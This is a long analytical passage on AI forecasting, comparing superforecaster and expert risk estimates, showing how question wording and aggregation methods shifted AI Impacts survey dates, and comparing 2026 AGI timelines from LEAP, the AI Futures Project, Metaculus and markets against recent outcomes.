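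Different expectations about when powerful AI would arrive explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median tournament forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% and the experts' was 2%, about nine times as high. In the survey, the organisers asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform the world on a similar scale, would exist by 2070. The medians rose to 1% and 6%, with the experts' still six times as high. The two groups also disagreed about what such an AI would do, and a few months of benchmark results couldn't have settled that.

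### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This makes a strong link unlikely but doesn't rule out a weak one. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from chance. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise makes any real correlation look smaller. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks also doesn't show that their estimates of extinction risk are better, since someone can correctly predict that AI will soon pass mathematics exams and still misjudge how dangerous it will be.

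The forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risks of extinction from AI by 2100, but these reciprocal scores may measure something other than forecasting accuracy. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Superforecasters got higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

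Answers to such questions can also depend heavily on the response format. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who have more practice with probabilities or had already formed a view.

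*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay republished in October 2026, argues that no validated method supports these numbers. The tournament's record so far gives no reason to disagree, but an unreliable estimate of a risk is not evidence that the risk is small.

The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he has, but the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 if he has not, because both groups thought he probably would not.

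## How question wording moved the dates in surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed far more AI researchers than the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did. It ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. People usually quote the year by which researchers in each round saw an even chance that machines would be able to do everything better than humans. In 2023 that year was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question was worded.

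AI Impacts randomly assigned people different versions of the questions. The groups were large enough that their average views should have been similar, so a big difference between their answers must come from the questions. This makes the survey a good experiment on wording, even if its forecasts turn out to be poor.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which went to people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. Some respondents forecast *high-level machine intelligence*, where unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast *full automation of labor*, where machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions excluded anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such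 as serving on a jury, and both included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

These are the median dates from all four rounds, with respondent numbers from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*:

| Round | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
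| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In every round, respondents put full automation of labor more than half a century later than machines that can do every task. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, those machines can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than they do.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but they suggest several explanations. One is that only the question about high-level machine intelligence told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This would explain the gap only if the people who forecast full automation of labor saw a large chance of a disaster that would set research back by decades. COVID-19 caused no such setback, and most people probably didn't read the wording that closely.

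The preceding questions are a more plausible cause. Before forecasting full automation of labor, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate are likely to give a late date for automating all jobs. The questions about single tasks asked about tasks such as folding laundry or writing a song that could pass for a new one by a popular musician, and respondents expected most of them to be feasible within ten years.

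Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and given the date when machines would actually replace all workers. Even a specialist review of AI forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), makes this mistake. It describes the survey's full automation of labor as requiring "economic deployment", which the definition explicitly ruled out.

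Respondents may have taken "task" to mean something narrow and well specified, while most jobs also involve vague responsibilities that nobody could write down as a list of tasks. This is a better explanation than that they thought of tasks as mental work and occupations as including physical work. The survey also asked when a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new home, and the median answer was 17 years, or 2040. If respondents thought robots would manage that by 2040, physical work alone can't explain a date of 2116.

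The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the instruction, the preceding questions and the definition all changed at once. It shows only that the three changes together moved the median by about 70 years.

The dates for full automation of labor are also unstable. Between 2022 and 2023, the median moved 48 years earlier, compared with 13 years for high-level machine intelligence and an average of one year for the 32 single tasks in both surveys. Sampling error doesn't easily explain the 48-year change, which was statistically significant among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.005). But it is hard to see what researchers could have learned in a year that would bring full automation 48 years closer and tasks such as folding laundry only one year closer. More likely, few of them had a firm view about a date a century away.

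### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied how it asked for forecasts. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years. Each respondent saw the same framing throughout. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the fixed periods for high-level machine intelligence as 10, 20 and 40 years.

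In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski re-examined the raw survey answers. When researchers were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, their median answer was 20 years away. When they were asked for the chance within 20 years, their median answer was 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years.

These answers contradict each other. Suppose each person has a probability curve in mind. If half of the people reach 50% within 20 years, then half would give a probability of at least 50% for that year, so the median should be 50%. The people who stated probabilities gave a median of 30%. A total of 1,714 people answered about this milestone, so the two groups were too large for luck to be a good explanation.

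The 20-year difference is about as large as the effect of eight years of AI progress. From 2016 to 2024, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042.

The fixed-years framing also gave later dates for other milestones, and Grace and colleagues report the same systematic difference in 2016 and 2022. One possible reason is that respondents asked for the year when the chance reaches 50% or 90% have to name a year even if they doubt it will ever get that high, whereas respondents asked for the chance within 20 years can give a low number. The periods in the question may also act as anchors, since a list that runs to 40 years can make 40 years seem a reasonable time to wait.

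Changes between rounds are easier to trust than the dates, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same and used both framings each time. In the 2023 answers, as processed by Grace and colleagues, the median was 34 years for the fixed-years group and 17 for the fixed-probabilities group. Even the longer of these was shorter than the combined 37 years from 2022, so researchers' expectations did shift earlier, and the framing does not explain the shift.

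### Turning three answers into a curve

Each respondent gave only three points on a probability curve. Grace and colleagues filled in the rest by fitting a *gamma distribution*, a family of curves that start at zero and approach 100%. The probability that the milestone is feasible within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = (1 / Γ(*k*)) × ∫ *u*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from 0 to *t*/*θ*

Here *θ* stretches the curve over a longer or shorter time, *k* changes its shape, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve approach 100%. Only *θ* and *k* can be adjusted, so the curve usually can't pass through all three answers exactly.

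When *k* is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*θ*), which means that as long as the milestone hasn't arrived, its chance of arriving in the next year stays the same. With *θ* = 57 years, the curve gives 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40, matching the median answers in the fixed-years group. It doesn't reach 90% for 131 years. The longest period in the question was 40 years, so the curve beyond that is extrapolated using the formula.

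For people who doubt that the milestone will ever arrive, the formula can supply even the median date. Here are two invented respondents whose answers are nearly identical:

| What the respondent believes | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will happen eventually | 5% | 11% | 20% | 124 years away |
| There is an even chance that it never happens | 6% | 11% | 20% | None |

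No gamma curve can represent the second person's view, because all gamma curves approach 100%. The analyst would fit a curve close to the first person's and record a median more than a century away. This matters most for full automation of labor, because its 2023 median was 93 years away, while the survey's fixed-years questions usually stopped at 50 years.

### The average curve and the middle curve

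Grace and colleagues then combined the hundreds of curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each date. An analyst could take the median instead, as in the compromise described in the section on Cooke's method.

Using an averaged curve instead of the median can move the early dates by decades. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the raw medians from the 2016 survey for full automation of labor as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The median respondent therefore put the 10% chance in 2066, while the averaged curve from that survey reached 10% before 2037. The averaged curve also includes the fixed-years answers, so the framing accounts for some of the difference, but a mean would usually reach 10% first anyway. The mean reaches 10% if one person in ten is certain and the other nine give no chance, whereas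 the median reaches it only if at least half give 10% or more.

The reverse happens at high probabilities. If a quarter of respondents think the milestone is almost impossible, the mean can't get much above 75%, but the median can. An averaged curve is therefore usually flatter than a median curve, with an earlier 20% date and a later 80% date. The 50% date can move either way. If five people give 5%, 10%, 40%, 90% and 95% for the same year, the mean is 48% and the median is 40%, so the averaged curve would reach 50% sooner.

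Taking the median of people's probabilities for each date gives the same curve as taking the median of their dates for each probability, for the same reason that the two framings are comparable. Using medians therefore avoids the dispute over whether to average probabilities or dates.

The median curve describes a typical researcher, but someone planning around the forecast has good reason to prefer the mean, because it keeps the views of confident minorities.

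### Merging the two milestones

Adamczewski treated the two milestones as one, the automation of "all tasks or occupations". The merged forecast for 2023 differs from both of the original ones:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | – | 2047 | – |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | – | 2116 | – |
| Merged | – | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

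Merging alone can't produce these dates. The original curve for high-level machine intelligence reached 50% by 2047, so an equal mix of the two original curves would give at least 25% by then, but the merged forecast gives only 20% by 2048. The original curve for full automation of labor was still below 50% in 2103, so an equal mix would be below 75% that year, but the merged forecast gives 80%. The 20% date is therefore later than in an equal mix and the 80% date is earlier, as happens when medians replace means.

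Merging the answers makes sense if both questions describe the same event, because the wording is then a source of error and combining the versions cancels some of it. If respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is a forecast of neither. The answers don't show which is true, because a date doesn't show how the respondent understood "task".

For a very short summary, AI Impacts recommends giving the range 2048 to 2103 rather than a single year. This is better than quoting 2047 alone, although the range contains only 60% of the probability. Adamczewski released the code for *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so others can repeat the analysis with different choices.

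### How far apart the researchers are

Neither kind of pooled curve shows how much respondents disagree. In 2023 the averaged forecast for high-level machine intelligence gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The same curve would result if every respondent held exactly that view, or if each was certain of a date and a tenth of those dates fell by 2027 and half by 2047.

The real answers fell between these extremes, and Grace and colleagues found a wide range of individual forecasts in both 2022 and 2023. The margin of error around the average shrank between the two rounds, but only because the later survey had almost four times as many respondents. A narrow margin means that the survey measured the average opinion precisely, not that researchers agree or that the average is likely to be right.

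Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. Grace and colleagues also asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date. 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much". The predicted dates varied so widely that some of that 44% probably disagreed with other researchers more than they realised.

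### The 2024 round and what has happened since

The gap between the milestones appeared again in the December 2024 survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 and full automation of labor a 50% chance by 2098. AI Impacts still couldn't explain the difference. The 56-year gap is the smallest so far, mainly because the date for full automation became 18 years earlier, while the date for high-level machine intelligence became only five years earlier.

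Portfolio gives only dates that combine the two framings, so its figures don't show whether the fixed-years group again gave later answers. It probably did, since it had done so in all three earlier rounds.

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for this round and got 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies, who would have known the most about unreleased models, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

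All these medians record past opinion. The 2024 answers were 21 months old when the results came out, and by then AI had already done some things that researchers in 2023 had expected to be decades away. Their median estimates were 22 years for proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals and 27 years, or 2050, for solving a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI shared a solution to one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, about 24 years before the median date.

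A forecast can be reasonable even if the event comes early. If the chance of success was the same every year, a median of 27 years implies about a 7% chance within the first three. Scoring the forecasts this early also exaggerates how pessimistic the researchers were. Still, 7% is low, and the forecasts for mathematics now look far too cautious.

The same is probably true of computing. In 2023, when people named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, 91 answers fell under "Computer and Mathematical", more than under any other category. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's AI system Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that the company added to its software. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' work for every workday of human labour. People still do part of the work, but computing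 is unlikely to be the last occupation to become automatable.

In 2023 the researchers' median forecast was 24 years for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, but 27 years for one of those tasks, solving a famous open problem in mathematics. This is further evidence that their dates don't come from one consistent picture of the future. It isn't strictly a contradiction, because different people answered the two questions and machines could outperform humans at mathematics without solving any particular problem.

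### Which framing is more accurate

Grace and colleagues say they don't know whether the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities framing gives more accurate forecasts, and they weight the two equally. That is reasonable without evidence favoring either, but the published median depends partly on this choice. The 2023 median for high-level machine intelligence would have been about 2040 using only the fixed-probabilities answers and about 2057 using only the fixed-years answers.

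The fixed-probabilities framing asks directly for the median date, so analysts don't have to extrapolate it from probabilities for earlier years. The fixed-years framing lets people say that the milestone may never arrive, and it produces forecasts that analysts can score on a known date. It also gives planners the kind of answer they tend to need, such as the chance of a milestone within ten years.

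AI became capable of advanced mathematics earlier than expected, which favours the fixed-probabilities framing because that framing gives earlier dates. But any method that gives earlier dates will look better when progress is faster than expected. The optimists on the 2015 wind panel looked better for the same reason.

A fairer test would score both framings on many tasks, including those that AI still can't do. The 2016 round now allows a first attempt, because one group of respondents gave probabilities for 2026. An analyst could estimate the other group's probabilities for 2026 from its fitted curves and compare the two groups' Brier scores. Random assignment would make the comparison fair, but the tasks all depend on progress in the same technology, so a better score for either framing would still be close to a single observation.

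## What the AI medians published in 2026 measure

AI Impacts could measure how much its wording affected the answers because it gave different people different questions. Most other groups that forecast advanced AI each ask their own question, and word it only one way. The median dates cited in 2026 ranged from 2027 to 2050.

Some forecasts give a date without defining the event. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a State of AI Report every autumn, with predictions for the next 12 months. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the last prediction in the October 2026 report is just "AGI 2027", with no definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Benaich grades the predictions a year later, and he scored the previous ten as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. But it's hard to see how anyone could grade "AGI 2027" without a definition.

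Even careful forecasters use "timelines" to mean different things. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several meanings, including the time until AI has a certain ability, until people can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead.

### The events behind the dates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Every month the institute surveys AI scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public replied in one early round.

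The eighth round included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming this happens, the year they expected it.

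The AI Futures Project is the small research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's forecasts for two events. The first is the arrival of a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, roughly the point when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is the arrival of *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

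Metaculus's best-known AGI question requires a single system to pass a long Turing test, do well on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* describes the forecast as a continuously updated community median. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that median as of early 2026, along with two market prices. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) gives figures for Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong competitive record.

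| Forecast | Event | Condition | Who and when | Framing and aggregation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Years for fixed probabilities, median answer | 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) |
| LEAP superforecasters | Same | Same (80% likely) | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 |
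| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Six authors, November 2026 | Each author's own judgment, not pooled | All six say it will likely arrive in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Same | Same | Probability by a fixed date, range given | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system passes a list of tests | None | Almost 2,000 users, early 2026 | Whole curves, median favouring recent forecasts | 2033 (25% by 2029) |
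| Samotsvety | AGI | None | Eight forecasters, probably January 2023 | Years for fixed probabilities, combined | 2041 (10% by 2026) |
| Kalshi | OpenAI achieves AGI | None | Traders, January 2026 | Market price for a fixed deadline | 40% by 2030 |
| Polymarket | AGI | None | Traders, early 2026 | Market price for a fixed deadline | 9% by 2027 |

The last four rows are less reliable because their figures come from news articles, not from the forecasters. TechBullion gives the median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers as 2040, but AI Impacts published it as 2047. ABC Money dates the Samotsvety forecast to January 2026, but the numbers appear to be the ones the team gave in January 2023, two months before the release of GPT-4. If so, the 2041 figure doesn't show what good forecasters think now.

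The market prices don't give a median date. Kalshi's contract covers only one company, so it could pay nothing even if a competitor built AGI in 2028. Polymarket's 9% probably reflects some belief in early AGI. Forgone interest alone could produce about that price over two years, but the exchange now pays interest on open positions.

### Reading the 2050 forecast

LEAP's 2050 date for AGI assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, so it is not the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI overall. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will agree by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 if we interpolate linearly between the published points. This is approximate because the median answers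 to the two questions may come from different people.

The condition also makes the range look earlier than it is. Without it, the 25% chance by 2039 becomes about 20%, and the 75% chance by 2065 becomes about 60%.

AGI could also exist for some time before most of the panel agrees that it does. The institute's article explains the question correctly, but its heading says experts expect AGI itself by 2050. A footnote also overstates the requirement, describing a system that beats "the top human performance", when the full definition requires it to beat only the 90th percentile.

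### Why one group has 2027 and another 2050

The AI Futures Project's median of 2027 and the LEAP experts' median of 2050 differ in every column of the table, so they are less directly opposed than they look.

The biggest difference is the event being forecast. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to be good at AI research, inside one company, at whatever cost the company will pay. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale at a limited price and do well in law, accounting and every other non-physical occupation, and a panel has to agree that it does. The AI Futures Project expects a short gap between these events because automated researchers would quickly build better AI. Someone who expected slower progress after the first event could accept 2027 for it and 2050 for the second.

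The forecasts also assume different conditions. The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out the possibility that governments or companies deliberately hold AI back for, say, ten years, which an unconditional forecast would include. LEAP panelists had to allow for such a slowdown unless it lasted until 2100.

Part of the gap between the two groups also comes from when they answered. LEAP's panelists answered in spring. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. That report was the biggest reason for the new forecasts. According to TheZvi, Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030 beforehand. On Lifland's figures, the gap would have been roughly three years smaller if both groups had answered in the same month.

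*Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is a fairer comparison with LEAP's AGI because it covers all white-collar work, though it requires better performance. The AI Futures Project gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the median LEAP expert gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. Most of the gap therefore remains even when the events are more closely matched.

The new forecasts also depend heavily on one company, Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues checked them with several models, which mostly predict a Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The models extrapolate different quantities, such as the share of Anthropic's research that AI already automates, but most use METR's estimate or Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety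 community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence. TheZvi accepts that timelines should shorten, but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The AI Futures Project's April and August forecasts are for different milestones, so comparing only their dates is misleading. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an *Automated Coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. That date is about six months later, but it is for a more demanding milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described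 their timelines as slightly shorter than before.

In a note published after the original scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues explain that the year in the title was the one they considered most likely, and that their medians were later. A year can be the most likely with a probability of only 15%, if every other year has a lower probability.

### Two groups of forecasters, 14 years apart

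Metaculus users had a median of 2033, and LEAP's superforecasters, who also have experience of scored forecasting, had a median of 2047. Metaculus's definition is stricter in one respect because, unlike LEAP's, it requires the system to handle physical parts. But a system built specifically for Metaculus's tests could pass them all without being able to do most people's jobs, whereas LEAP requires competence in every non-physical occupation, at a price employers could afford.

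The panels also differ. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and people who expect AI soon may be more likely to take part, whereas the institute recruited superforecasters for their forecasting records on other subjects. Metaculus updates continuously and gives recent forecasts more weight, while LEAP's figure reflects a single point in time.

Correcting for LEAP's condition widens the gap. The superforecasters' median of 2047 is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, so their unconditional median must be later.

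Forecasters within a group can disagree even when the columns match completely. In spring 2026, five forecasters at Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, had individual medians of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050 for superhuman AI. The middle one is 2031, and the average is almost 2036.

### One question, three answers

LEAP also asked all its groups some identically worded questions, so differences in definition can't explain the different dates. One was about METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. Panelists forecast what the 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026 and when it would reach eight hours. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

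| Group | Time horizon at the end of 2026 | Median date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The three groups gave similar forecasts for the rest of 2026, but their median dates for an eight-hour time horizon differed by up to nine years. Their 2026 forecasts all imply that the time horizon would double roughly every seven or eight months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours by about the end of 2027, earlier than any group's median date. Panelists may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without connecting them. The second explanation seems more likely for the public, whose answers imply that the time horizon would double in eight months and then take about ten years to grow from three hours to eight.

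The superforecasters gave an earlier date than the experts on this question, as they did for AGI. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected faster AI progress than superforecasters did.

### A guess about votes reported as a probability

In LEAP's first results, the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario for AI progress (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In this scenario, AI would outcompete any human software engineer and cut years of research to days or weeks.

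The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose the rapid scenario at the end of 2030, with "slow" and "moderate" as the alternatives, not how probable that scenario was. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why the two differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

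LEAP scored this question by squared error, so 36% would have been the best answer for that expert. Under absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more likely case. An expert who misread the question would have said 23%. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it, and the question was three and a half pages long, so others probably misread it too.

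The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the question, arguing that forecasts can be scored by counting the panel's votes even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that asking about the panel separates a stubborn expert's own view from what that expert thinks others will say. He added that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings because several pieces of evidence supported each one.

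titotal accepted that the other findings stood. But the need for a scoreable question is no reason to leave out the simple one, and titotal's suggestion was to ask for both, the expert's own probability and the expected vote. The 2022 tournament had already done this for its long-range questions. LEAP's AGI question in 2026 is an improvement in one respect, because it asks for the probability of a majority and not for a share of votes. It still doesn't ask when the panelists themselves expect AGI to exist.

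### Three scenarios and no standstill

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem with the 23%, also pointed out that even the slow scenario in the same question included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Bouchard put the chance of AI gaining the abilities in that scenario by then at well under 1 in 1,000. Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032, and an optimistic analyst at Morgan Stanley expected one around 2035. If the slowest option already assumes a lot of progress, it may raise people's expectations, much as a list of years can anchor their answers.

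One of the report's authors, not speaking officially for the institute, replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered futures with less progress than it described. The author said some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Adding more scenarios would have made a long question longer, and other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. The author agreed that framing matters in any survey and said LEAP was testing it. The institute had also promised to make clear that the figures were about the best match.

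The "best match" wording addresses the complaint that people expecting a standstill had nothing to choose, but not the complaint about anchoring, because someone can understand the instruction perfectly and still be influenced by the examples. Measuring that influence would require showing different scenarios to different panelists, the kind of comparison the AI Impacts experiment made for tasks and occupations. Without it, we don't know the direction or size of any bias.

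### How recent forecasts have scored

Most of the short-range AI forecasts scored since 2025 were too low. The table compares some of them with the outcomes that Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute reported. FrontierMath is the test of very hard mathematics described earlier, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
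| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | LEAP experts: 14%; Todd: 23% | At least 33% by around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
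| Largest AI company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most people's but only a third of the actual score. Todd had expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, so AI was more than three years ahead of the forecast on this test. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three were inside the stated range and two were much too low. Only the median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

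LEAP's experts answered the programming question between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the score the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. The test had only 15 problems, so this result alone is weak evidence that the experts were off by five years. A reader's comment pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the problems, while four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. But Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, so luck on a few problems doesn't fully explain the experts' error.

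The forecasts were off by the most years in mathematics. In summer 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one. The 60% forecast will score fairly well if the question resolves "yes", but it implies only about a 6% chance in the first year if the chance was the same every year. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the researchers' median date for solving a comparable problem was about 2054, so they were further off than LEAP's experts.

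Leaders of AI companies made the opposite mistake, though by less, and expected progress too soon. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would take six months took six to 18 months. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the group judged progress to be about two thirds of the pace in *AI 2027* and moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. By August it put the pace at 70–90%. It then interpreted an estimate from METR as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. That forecast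 appeared in an update by Lifland and colleagues that described them as somewhat more confident than before.

### Which forecasts get a score

Early scoring again makes forecasters look too pessimistic, because a forecast that was too low can be proved wrong as soon as a record score passes it, while one that was too high can't be proved wrong until the year is over. This can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it makes early results look more one-sided than the full set will be.

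The choice of tasks matters more. Benchmarks consist of problems whose answers a computer can check, and AI has improved fastest on these. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon is only a third to a half as long as on METR's. The horizon is therefore 40 to 60 times as long on the easily checked tasks as on the randomly picked ones.

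Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar case using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted. Forecasters who looked far too cautious about benchmarks might therefore look too bold about ordinary research work.

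The scores for *AI 2027* depend on the same choice. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI progress, broke down the scenario's early score of 65%. AI's boost to researchers' productivity had reached only 17% of the predicted level and revenue had reached 80%, while benchmark scores and data centre construction raised the average. Revenue later exceeded the prediction.

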